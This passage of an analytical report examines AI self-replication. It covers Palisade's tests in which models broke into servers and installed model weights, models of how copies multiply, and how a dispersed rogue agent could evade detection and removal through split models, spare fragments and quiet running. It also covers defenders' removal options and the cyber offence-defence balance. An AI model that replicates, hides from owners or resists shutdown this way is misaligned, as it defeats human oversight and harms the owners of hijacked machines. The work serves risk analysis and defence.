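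| Model | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal, of total | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 of 43 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 40 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 of 127 | 0 |
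| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 82 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 of 124 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 of 26 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 of 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 of 59 | 16 (33%) |

Only the Qwen models copied their own weights. The weights of the Claude and GPT models stay on their developers' servers, where the models can't reach them, so Palisade had these models install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 is therefore the rate at which a strong model could install a weaker one.

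GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, and including those runs lowers its success rate from 33 to 15 per cent. Including refusals lowers Opus 4.6's rate from 81 to about 72 per cent. The higher figures are more relevant to autonomous cyber-weapons, because anyone who has an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

The rise in successful replication from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 came from getting better at moving a large model and setting it up, not from better hacking. Opus 4 gained administrator control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but transferred the weights in only eight and got a copy to answer in two. Opus 4.5 also broke in every time and transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but then usually failed to get the model working. Developers of coding agents want agents that can do this kind of technical work, so the skill will probably keep improving whether or not anyone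 works on replication.

Palisade then tested whether the copies could spread to more machines. The researchers saved a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B and used it as the starting point for an attack on a second machine with a different flaw, then did the same for a third. The success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first step to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. An agent with only one attempt at each step would complete all three about once in a thousand times.

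The losses came during copying, when an agent might run out of room in its working memory or give up on a transfer that took too long. The decline doesn't mean that the copies were worse hackers than the original, since the share that gained administrator control rose from 64 per cent at the first step to 94 and 96 per cent at the next two. The targets also differed from step to step, and the gap between 9 and 6 per cent is small enough to be due to chance.

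In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Palisade gave it one prompt on the first machine. It broke into the second, installed itself and passed on the prompt, and the new copy attacked the third. It made three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, before the researchers stopped it. At the 33 per cent success rate from the main experiment, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries. So the demonstration shows that a model can copy itself from machine to machine over the real internet, but gives little idea of how often it would succeed.

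### How easy the targets were

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, told The Guardian that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each website had a single simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection. It also held login details for the whole machine, which real websites rarely do. The prompt gave the agent its target's address, and every target had a GPU big enough to run the model, which few machines on the internet have.

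O'Reilly also says that sending 100 gigabytes of files across a company's network at every break-in would be so conspicuous that a skilled attacker would never do it. This is convincing for an ordinary office network, but less so for the machines the agent most needs, because organisations that own powerful GPUs routinely move large models around. In some successful runs, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its host, without the researchers suggesting it. This would look to a network monitor like an engineer downloading a popular model.

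Most machines that a worm like the one from Guan's team would capture have no GPU and never receive the model, so the objection doesn't apply to them either. But they have to keep exchanging messages with a machine that has a GPU, and defenders could look for that traffic.

### How many successors each copy leaves

A population of agents grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before defenders remove it. The average number of successors is

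R = p × k

where p is the chance that one attempt produces a working copy, and k is the number of attempts a copy makes before its removal. If R is above 1, the population grows. If R is below 1, it dies out, however many copies there were at the start. Epidemiologists use a similar number for diseases.

At Opus 4's success rate (p = 0.06), a copy needs more than 16 attempts to average one success, since 0.06 × 16 is 0.96. At Qwen3.6-27B's rate (p = 0.33), it needs more than three. The next table shows how long these attempts would take if each took as long as Palisade's successful copies did.

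| Success per attempt | Attempts needed for growth | Time at 30 to 60 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17 | 8.5 to 17 hours |
| 19% | 6 | 3 to 6 hours |
| 33% | 4 | 2 to 4 hours |
| 81% | 2 | 1 to 2 hours |

R is an average, so a small population can still die out by bad luck. Suppose p is 0.33 and every copy makes exactly four attempts, so that R is 1.32. If the attempts are independent, a line that starts from a single copy has a more than 40 per cent chance of dying out. An attacker can avoid this by releasing twenty copies at once.

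The calculation also treats removals as independent, which could overstate the agent's ability to spread. If defenders learn to recognise one copy, they may be able to find many others at the same time, which would lower k for all of them.

Defenders can end an outbreak without stopping every attack. Halving p has the same effect on R as halving the time each copy survives, and doing both cuts R to a quarter. But intrusions now typically go unnoticed for 11 days, in which time a copy could make more than 260 hour-long attempts. Even if only 6 per cent succeeded, the copy would have about 16 successors. By this arithmetic, an agent as poor at replication as Opus 4 could multiply as long as it had new machines to attack.

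### Running out of machines

Palisade built a public simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of targets. With Opus 4.6's success rate, the simulator produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, and the researchers call this an upper limit. If 81 per cent of the copies each add another every 45 minutes, 16 rounds produce about the same number. At that rate, the population would double every 53 minutes, not much slower than the Code Red worm.

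The figure is too high even as an upper limit for a self-sufficient agent. It is based on every generation having Opus's skill, but in the experiment Opus installed Qwen. Opus would have to direct all the attacks from Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic could switch it off. Qwen3.6-27B can copy itself, and at its success rate of 33 per cent, the same sixteen rounds produce about 100 copies.

The number of targets is also limited. In the logistic equation, N for a full copy is the number of machines that the agent can reach, break into and run its model on. If there were 1,000 such machines in the world, a population that doubled every 53 minutes would take most of them within half a day and then stop growing. Better hacking would raise N somewhat, but a faster agent would only reach the same limit sooner.

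p also falls when vulnerable machines are scarce. Palisade measured success only against machines known to be vulnerable. If only one in a hundred of the GPU machines an agent finds has a flaw it can use, p would drop from 0.81 to 0.0081, even with the skill of Opus 4.6. A copy would then need 124 attempts to replace itself, which would take nearly four days at 45 minutes each. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, but they did not test this. An ordinary scanning program can search millions of addresses with little effort, so locating candidates should be the easier part. The agent needs much longer to work out which of them it can break into.

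A ceiling on the number of copies doesn't limit the number of victims in the same way. An agent running elsewhere can attack a power company's control room even if the control room has no GPU. A hundred copies on stolen servers could each work through a long list of targets without installing themselves there. Such an outbreak would involve far fewer copies than Code Red but could do more harm.

### Smaller models on cheaper machines

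As capable models shrink, more machines can run them. Qwen3.6-27B did better in Palisade's test than the larger Qwen3.5-122B and needs one data-centre GPU instead of two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, expects top consumer graphics cards to handle models of its size.

In research published on 12 October 2026, Anthropic ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a small Google model, across 15 Android television boxes working together, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026). The boxes cost about $55 each. In a separate test on a virtual network, one model managed the spread of another to all eight available machines in four out of five trials, the Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură*. The first test shows that weak devices can share the work of running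 a model, and the second shows that a model can be installed across a simple network. Neither shows an agent capturing television boxes in people's homes and running on them.

Anthropic found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the separate tasks of replication but could not reliably complete the whole process. It forecast that models of this size could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Earlier in the year, the company had removed autonomous replication from the capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards under its policy.

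Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis and saw some "vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, considered the scenario reasonable to study after the summer's incidents but warned against reading it as a prediction, because nobody yet knows how likely it is.

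Spreading one model over many weak devices also means the agent must break into more machines to gain each successor. If a copy needs 15 devices and 33 per cent of break-in attempts succeed, one successor takes about 45 attempts, compared with three for a single server. The copy may also stop working if a few owners unplug their devices. The agent does better this way only if cheap devices are much easier to break into than servers, or so numerous that it never runs out of them.

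## How a dispersed agent keeps running and how it could be removed

An agent that has copied itself to someone else's computer can stay only until the owner wipes the machine, switches it off or reclaims the processors. To last for months without operators, the agent needs processors, money or stolen logins to get more of them, a way for its copies to work together, and a way to stay hidden.

### What a rogue agent has to keep doing

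The HACCA researchers divide this work into five tactics. The agent must set up and maintain the machines it runs on, coordinate its copies, acquire computing power and money, avoid detection and shutdown, and adapt as defences change. Operators can do some of this for an agent, but their help leaves traces that could identify them. A rogue agent has to do all of it alone. The researchers therefore consider loss of control unlikely with early HACCAs, which would have to support themselves, stick to their own aims and resist tampering at the same time.

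How hard it is for a dispersed agent to keep running depends on the processors it needs. The researchers guess that the first model good enough for a HACCA will have 1 to 10 trillion weights and need tens to hundreds of Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs. The copies in Palisade's experiment ran on one or two GPUs, but those models were far less capable.

Suppose a data-centre GPU rents for $2 an hour. Fifty of them would cost about $876,000 a year, which is most of the budget for an OC3 operation, the level of a well-known criminal group. The agent would have to run a successful criminal business just to pay for its computing. One GPU would cost about $17,500 a year, which petty fraud might cover.

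Renting also requires passing identity checks. In RepliBench, the 2025 replication tests, agents could navigate cloud providers' systems but failed the identity checks completely. Newer models may do better. An agent could instead use a stolen login to an AI company's service, but the company could cut it off as soon as it noticed the unusual activity.

METR studied this kind of agent in 2024 with its rogue replication model. According to Air and colleagues, the model treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays releases. These decisions came before Palisade's results, and Anthropic's research in October 2026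 suggests that replication deserves more attention than it gets in current policies.

The copies also have to coordinate. A single controller is simplest, but defenders who find that controller can stop every copy at once. If the copies pass messages among themselves, defenders can't stop them all by seizing one machine, though decisions take longer to spread. Copies that never communicate give defenders no messages to trace, but they can't share what they learn and may get in one another's way. The July attack on Hugging Face had coordinators, and activity fell sharply when they stopped running.

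### Full copies, split models and spare fragments

A dispersed agent could keep a full copy of its model on each of many machines. Each copy could then work alone, so removing one would not affect the others. But each machine would need enough GPU memory for the whole model, and few machines have that much.

Alternatively, the agent could split one model across several smaller machines. A large model calculates in layers, so each machine can hold some of the layers and pass its results to the next. Suppose eight machines in different places hold one model, and a message takes 50 milliseconds to get from one to another. To write each token, the model needs eight of these journeys, including the one from the last machine back to the first:

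8 × 0.05 seconds = 0.4 seconds per token

A plan 10,000 tokens long would take 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes, to generate, even if the calculations took no time. Inside one data centre, where a message might take half a millisecond, the delay for the whole plan would be 40 seconds.

Some software reduces the delay by guessing several tokens ahead and having the large model check them together. If an average of three tokens passed each check, the plan would take about 22 minutes. Reading is less sensitive to delay because a model can process a whole document in one pass, but it requires sending more data. If each machine sends the next one 16 kilobytes per token, a 100,000-token document requires sending 1.6 gigabytes at each of seven handovers. Over connections of 100 megabits per second, that could take 15 minutes in total.

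An agent this slow could still run a campaign lasting months. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on "The Last Ones", and an agent would normally read most of these rather than write them. If it wrote 1% of them, a model split across eight machines would spend 4.6 days on network delay. That delay would seriously handicap the agent if defenders had noticed it and were closing off its access minute by minute.

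Splitting also makes the model fragile, because it stops if any one of the machines does. If each machine is available 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all eight are available together only 66 per cent of the time. Storing each fragment on two machines keeps a complete set available 98 per cent of the time, but requires breaking into sixteen machines instead of eight.

This third arrangement, with spare fragments, is the basis of what Dubber and Lazar call a "self-healing network". When some hosts disappear, the others reroute the work and put new fragments elsewhere. Dubber and Lazar argue that defenders would have to find every fragment to be certain they had removed the agent, and that eliminating it might mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

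Repairs would be faster than ordinary detection. One-eighth of a 500-gigabyte model is 62.5 gigabytes, which takes about 83 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. If defenders found one machine a week, the network could easily replace each one.

A coordinated removal would be much more effective. Suppose defenders shut down machines simultaneously, and each of the sixteen has an even chance of being shut down. Each fragment then has a 75 per cent chance of surviving on at least one machine, but the chance that all eight fragments survive is only 10 per cent. If each machine held a full copy instead, about eight copies would still be running. Spare fragments protect an agent from scattered losses but give it little protection from a sudden large one, so defenders would do better to map the network quietly and then act all at once.

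To stop the agent, defenders therefore need only make sure that no complete set of fragments remains. Dubber and Lazar are wrong that every fragment has to be removed. Defenders would still have to prevent a restart, which would require a person or a program that is still running. Either could use a forgotten backup of the whole model or, if the agent was built on an open-weight model, download the model again.

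### Whether a model is too large to hide

Dubber and Lazar argue that even if copying such large files made an agent conspicuous, part of it, and perhaps all of it, might escape notice, because monitoring is patchy even in well-resourced networks. They cite four bulk thefts that nobody noticed in time: the breach of the American health insurer Anthem, the Cloud Hopper espionage campaign, the compromises of the file-transfer program MOVEit, and the leak of AT&T customer data in 2024.

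These cases are a fairly good answer to the objection about file transfer, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens after the transfer, because a thief can leave once the data is copied, while an agent has to stay and use the machine's processors. To respond quickly, the agent must also keep its weights in GPU memory between tasks, so the owner's programs may slow down or fail for lack of memory.

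An agent risks being noticed once when it transfers to a machine, but every day that it runs there. If the chance of being noticed is 5 per cent each time, the agent has a 95 per cent chance of completing the transfer unnoticed but only a 21 per cent chance of then running unnoticed for a month. On any machine that somebody uses and watches, heavy processor use is therefore probably harder to hide than the transfer.

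An agent can hide more easily on machines that nobody watches. Criminals already run cryptocurrency-mining programs on other people's computers, and some owners don't notice for a long time despite the sustained processor use. Dubber and Lazar suggest idle GPU clusters and neglected mining farms as hosts, which would suit an agent because nobody is watching them either. Providers of rented machines expect heavy use, so the payments and the customer's identity are more likely to reveal an agent there than the processor load.

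An agent could also run only intermittently, as Dubber and Lazar suggest. It would be less conspicuous, but it would also do less.

### The arithmetic of removal

The logistic equation for worms can include removal. Let m be the rate at which defenders remove copies, as a share of those running per unit of time:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − mI

As before, I is the number of copies, b is the rate at which each copy produces new ones when targets are plentiful, and N is the number of suitable machines. The population stops changing when the two terms on the right are equal, which happens at

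I = N(1 − m/b)

If m is greater than b, the population shrinks to nothing from any starting size. If m is smaller, the population settles near this level, with new copies replacing the ones defenders remove. The ratio b/m is the average number of successors each early copy leaves, so b > m is the same condition as R > 1.

Suppose 1,000 machines in the world could run the agent, and each copy at first produces a new one every two days, so b is 0.5 a day. This is far slower than in Palisade's demonstration because the agent now has to find its own targets. The table shows what happens at different rates of removal. The second column gives the time defenders would need to remove half of the copies if no new ones appeared. The first row sets this to 11 days, which is how long intrusions typically go unnoticed.

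| Removal rate m, per day | Time to remove half | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.063 | 11 days | Settles at about 870 copies |
| 0.25 | 2.8 days | Settles at 500 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 days | Settles at 200 |
| 0.6 | 28 hours | Dies out from 800 copies in about seven weeks |
| 1.0 | 17 hours | Dies out from 800 copies in about 12 days |

Faster removal helps little at first. When defenders work four times as fast, the population falls from about 870 to 500, and the agent is still everywhere it needs to be. A modest further increase in speed, between the third and fourth rows, ends the outbreak.

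Fixing the vulnerable machines helps more, because it lowers both N and b. If owners fix half of them, N falls to 500, and b falls to 0.25 because half of the agent's attempts now fail. A removal rate of 0.25, which earlier left 500 copies running, would then be just enough to shrink the population slowly towards zero.

In this model too, hiding slows the agent's spread. If each copy attacks only a tenth as often to attract less attention, its b falls to 0.05 a day, below even the slowest removal rate in the table. The population would then survive only if half of the quieter copies went undetected for at least two weeks. Attacking less often could make sense for an agent that already has all the machines it needs, but it is risky for one that has just escaped with a few copies.

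The equation assumes that a cleaned machine can be infected again. This is wrong if the owner also fixes the flaw, although an agent that finds new flaws could still get back in. The equation also keeps m constant, but m might jump when defenders learn to recognise the agent, or fall when the agent learns how it was detected. It gives only an average, which cannot describe the last few copies, one of which might sit on a disconnected disk until somebody plugs it in.

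### What past removals teach

The Conficker worm shows how long an unwanted program can last after its makers can no longer use it. The worm generated new web addresses each day, and infected computers checked them for instructions. In early 2009 Microsoft, other companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a working group to register or block those addresses before the makers could use them. The makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 possible addresses a day across more than 100 national domains, so the group had to get registries around the world to cooperate. The new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, and the makers used this channel at least once.

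The working group largely took away the makers' control of the worm, but it could not clean other people's computers. Six years later, nearly a million were still infected, down from an estimated peak of 8 to 15 million, so the number had halved about every one and a half to two years. Removal itself was somewhat faster, because new infections offset part of it. Many owners had no reason to act because the worm did nothing they noticed.

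An AI agent would be harder to disable than Conficker because it could still decide what to do next after being cut off from its makers. But it would need far better hardware than an old office computer, such as an expensive GPU, and the owner of one has more reason to find out why the GPU is busy.

Other removals went faster because defenders could use the malware's own channels. In 2021 police in several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malware, and sent the infected machines an update that deleted Emotet. GameOver Zeus was harder to seize because its machines relayed commands to one another, but in 2014 police and researchers disrupted this relay and cut the machines off from their operators. WannaCry had a flaw that let a researcher halt it by registering one web address.

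Defenders might be able to remove a group of AI agents the same way if the agents, like those in the July attack, couldn't verify who was giving them orders. But defenders shouldn't count on finding such a weakness, and even if they do, the removal may not last. The criminals who ran Emotet had rebuilt it by the end of 2021. A rogue agent has no human operators to do this, but any copy that defenders missed could try to rebuild the group.

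### Last resorts

If targeted removal failed, governments might consider more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2025), examines three that the United States might be able to use quickly and without other countries' help. It assumes an AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens people or the American government with imminent catastrophe.

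| Option | What it would do | Cost | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude nuclear explosions | Damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Wrecked power grids and other infrastructure; possible nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield equipment; the effect on real systems is unknown |
| Shutting down the internet | Stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services | The internet has too many alternative routes, and existing copies would survive |
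| AI tools that compete with the rogue AI or hunt it | Take its processors or delete its copies | People might lose control of the tools as well | Nobody has built them; restrictions that keep them safe might make them too weak |

The nuclear option would take 50 to 100 weapons to cover the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land, because a single explosion produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the pulse tenfold, which would make a data centre inside it harder to destroy. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer doubts that the conditions for using this option could ever be met.

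For the internet, he considers interfering with the systems that route traffic, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting the main exchanges and undersea cables. Disabling the directory is the most practical of the three, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level are American. But other machines keep copies of its records, so most lookups would probably continue for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physical disconnection is harder because there are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 cables in operation or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic without ending it.

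A shutdown would affect the three arrangements differently. A model split across continents would stop at once, while a full copy inside a power company's network could keep running. Vermeer points out that a shutdown would only contain the AI, and that people would then have to remove it without the internet to coordinate their work. In the earlier example, even a perfect shutdown that reduced b to zero would leave about 870 copies, which would take more than three months to clear at the slowest removal rate in the table. Few societies could manage without the internet for that long, so a shutdown makes sense only if people are ready to remove the copies quickly.

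Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work, though he calls them highly speculative. One kind would spread between computers and use up the processors that the rogue AI needs. The other would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Defenders would have more computing power, because they could run this second tool in whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could. But a program that breaks into computers around the world to remove another program is itself an autonomous cyber-weapon. A built-in off switch would make it safer, but Vermeer notes that the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

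Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. These conclusions are sound for the AI he assumes, which can survive without human maintainers and affect the physical world on a large scale, but they are too pessimistic for an agent that depends on 1,000 identifiable machines. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and says these would probably be better when authorities know where the targets are.

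Governments would also need to know who, if anyone, was directing the agent. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior American security officials had to respond to a global cyber attack by rogue AI agents, and attribution was a key need in deciding how to respond internationally. If another state is directing the agent, threatening that state might stop the attack. If nobody is, the two governments need each other's help to clear their networks, and a threat could prevent that cooperation.

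AI companies are working on less drastic measures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their resources, because a powerful system that runs on many computers has "no single plug to pull". OpenAI says it aims for fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Automatic shutdown could have saved days in July, when people saw warnings and misjudged them, but it would work only while the agent was still running on machines the company controlled.

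### A takeover of the internet within a year

Dario Amodei's warning of September 2026 implies that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet by some time between March and September 2027. According to Gulf News, his essay described a network of AI bots linked by malware that could cause billions of dollars in damage, and more if AI became more powerful without guardrails. The near-term losses he gives are on the scale of WannaCry and NotPetya, well below Posner's standard of catastrophe.

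His dates are also earlier than the HACCA estimates, which run from late summer 2027 to spring 2028 even at the faster rates of progress. A swarm might do a lot of damage without HACCA-level skill, but keeping control of the machines during an organised effort to remove it would be harder.

John Thickstun's objection is mainly about persistence. He accepts that a model able to replicate on other systems would be very hard to chase, because it could reappear in countries such as Russia, where the people trying to shut it down couldn't reach it. But he says very few places could host the most capable models, which means N in the equation is tiny.

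He is probably right about the strongest models of 2026, but his objection may not hold for long. According to Epoch AI, a single gaming GPU can run models that match the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. If that lag stayed the same, a model comparable to the leading ones of autumn 2026 could run on a gaming computer by autumn 2027, and N would include millions of machines. But Epoch's comparison uses standard benchmarks, and a small model that matches a large one on those may still be worse at a long cyber campaign.

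Other sceptics consider a takeover far-fetched because the internet is so divided and defences improve along with attacks. Large companies such as Google can strengthen their defences quickly, but schools, hospitals and water utilities can take years to fix their software. An agent could therefore lose access to the best-defended networks but remain in the rest for a long time.

In Anthony Aguirre's version of the scenario, the agent avoids most of these obstacles by running on rented hardware, and someone else pays the bill without knowing what it is for. The agent would not need to hijack GPUs, and it would look like any other customer to the cloud provider. But the provider could close the account, so the agent would last only until the provider or the person paying looked closely at what the machines were doing.

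## Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

The number of machines a rogue agent can take over depends on how many have flaws their owners haven't fixed. AI can raise or lower this number, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's developer. The offence-defence balance compares the resources attackers need to succeed with the resources defenders need to stop them.

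In land warfare, the rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's strength. Many people assume that in computer networks the attacker has the advantage instead. Healey (2021) writes in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* that attackers have had the advantage across the whole system for decades. Lohn (2025) finds in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that scholars lean towards this view but don't all agree. He also notes that estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million, so a single ratio for all of cyberspace would mean very little.

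Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders depends on the target, the skill of both sides and the timing. A gang that can break into a dental practice's network in an afternoon may still fail to break into a bank's after a year. The bank is also easier to attack in the week before it installs an urgent security fix than in the week after.

### Getting in and staying hidden

Defenders have to close every way into a network, because an attacker needs only one. Attempts take little effort to repeat, and many networks contain old systems that nobody updates any more. The attacker also chooses the target. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 companies once each has an 87 per cent chance of getting into at least one, while an attacker who makes one attempt on a particular company has only a 2 per cent chance. Spies usually need a particular target, but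 a rogue AI agent that needs a computer to run on can use whichever machine it can break into.

Once inside a network, the attacker has to avoid attention at every step. If each of ten steps has a 10 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acts on, the attacker finishes unnoticed only 35 per cent of the time. Defenders also run the network, so they can record everything that happens on it, plant decoys, isolate important machines and restore damaged ones from backups.

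Lohn collected nine arguments that favour attackers and nine that favour defenders, then considered how AI might change each of them. He concludes that cyberspace is too varied for one answer. Two of the arguments that favour defenders are that attackers risk escalation and lack legitimacy. Neither would restrain a rogue agent much, since it has no territory to retaliate against and nobody can arrest it.

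### What an attack costs and what it is worth

*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) compares the value of attack and defence, each minus its cost. Both depend on who is fighting and what they want, so Slayton thinks the offence-defence balance exists only for particular operations between particular adversaries. In her view, attackers seem to have a general advantage mainly because their goals are usually simpler and defenders often manage their systems badly.

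Her main case is Stuxnet. She estimates that it probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the Iranian nuclear programme by less than three months. Most of the cost on both sides was skilled labour. The attackers needed spies as well as hackers, because they had to know how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges, and people rarely write such things down.

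AI agents reduce the cost of hacking, but they can't steal knowledge that isn't stored on a computer. An attacker who wanted precise, secret sabotage would still have to pay much of what Stuxnet cost, though one content to make a plant stop working would need to know less about it. Slayton also warns against taking comfort from Stuxnet's cost, since both sides valued the outcome at far more than they spent.

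Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, apply similar reasoning to ordinary companies. Many of these have poor security and escape attack only because skilled hackers are scarce and can earn more elsewhere. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 5 per cent chance of producing a $10,000 ransom, so it is worth $500 on average. A criminal who would have to spend $5,000 worth of time on the attack would leave the firm alone. An agent that could do the job for $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against AISI's hardened range, would make the attack profitable.

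Murphy and Stone call such firms "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year. Such firms tend to spend more on security only after an attack. Waiting was often a reasonable gamble when attacks required human labour, but it becomes a worse one as attacks become cheaper.

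### When more effort favours defence

AI makes searching for flaws cheaper for everyone. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, use a simple model to ask who gains when both sides search harder. A piece of software has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, and on average there will be

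A × (N − D)/N

of these. The table gives the results for software with 1,000 flaws.

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws only the attacker has found | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one the defender missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 250 | 2 |
| 900 | 90 | 10 |
| 990 | 10 | 100 |

When attackers and defenders have each found few flaws, they have rarely found the same ones, so extra effort by both helps the attacker. Once each has found more than half, the defender has missed so few that further effort by both helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive.

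The last column shows that an attacker who needs just one flaw keeps an advantage for much longer. Even when the defender has found 900 flaws, an attacker who finds ten can expect one of them to work, with a ninetieth of the defender's effort.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search, which is unrealistic for software that changes every week. They also assume that attackers and defenders search independently. If both use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which would favour the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, but think defenders would clearly benefit if they could find most of the flaws in their software faster than programmers introduce new ones.

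The larger problem is that in this model a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a fix, and then every owner has to install it. If owners install only 60 per cent of the fixes and both sides find all 1,000 flaws, the attacker can still use 400 of them on a typical machine. That is only slightly below the maximum of about 417, which occurs when each side has found 833. If owners install half of the fixes or fewer, more searching by both sides never reduces the number of flaws the attacker can use.

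### The race to install a fix

A software flaw goes through four stages, though not always in this order: someone finds it, someone writes an exploit, the software's maker writes a fix, and users install the fix. If attackers find the flaw first, everyone is exposed until the fix arrives. If defenders find it first, the dangerous period often begins when the maker releases the fix, because attackers can compare the new version with the old one to see what changed.

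In a hypothetical case, a defender finds a flaw on day 0 and the software's maker releases a fix on day 14. A prompt company installs the fix two weeks later, and a slow company installs it after 90 days. Murphy and Stone cite an estimate that human specialists need about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working exploit. The table compares them with an AI agent that needs one day.

| | Exploit takes three weeks | Exploit takes one day |
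|---|---|---|
| Maker releases the fix | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Attacker has an exploit | Day 35 | Day 15 |
| Prompt company installs the fix | Day 28 | Day 28 |
| Slow company installs the fix | Day 104 | Day 104 |
| Prompt company is exposed for | 0 days | 13 days |
| Slow company is exposed for | 69 days | 89 days |

The slow company was already exposed, and its risk has grown somewhat. The prompt company was safe and is now exposed even though its practices haven't changed, which is why Murphy and Stone argue that catching up with today's best practice will not be enough. Writing the fix sooner helps only when attackers already know about the flaw, so it doesn't help either company here, because the attacker also starts work sooner.

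AI has sped up the first three stages. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43, taking 45 minutes on average. The worm that Guan and colleagues built turned published warnings into working attacks.

Organizations are still slow to install fixes, partly for good reasons. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes a Microsoft security update from April that often failed on one version of Windows Server and could make the machines that manage a network's accounts restart repeatedly. Microsoft issued repairs on 19 April. A company that waited a week before installing the update would have avoided the fault but left the original flaws open for that week. Fixes are also becoming more frequent. Oracle used to release its main security updates every three months but has moved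 to monthly releases, which means more work for every customer.

Attackers had become faster before AI could help them much. Mandiant reported that the average time from the release of a fix to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. The average covers only flaws that were exploited, and most flaws never are.

There is little sign so far of a surge in exploited vulnerabilities in 2026. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of recorded vulnerabilities had risen sharply in the first half of the year, but the number attackers exploited was not growing. This fits Murphy and Stone's view that attackers already had more flaws than they could use and were short of skilled people. If so, the number exploited could stay flat until AI agents can do the skilled work, and then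 rise quickly. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google has confirmed the first case of criminals or spies using an AI-developed exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

### Project Glasswing

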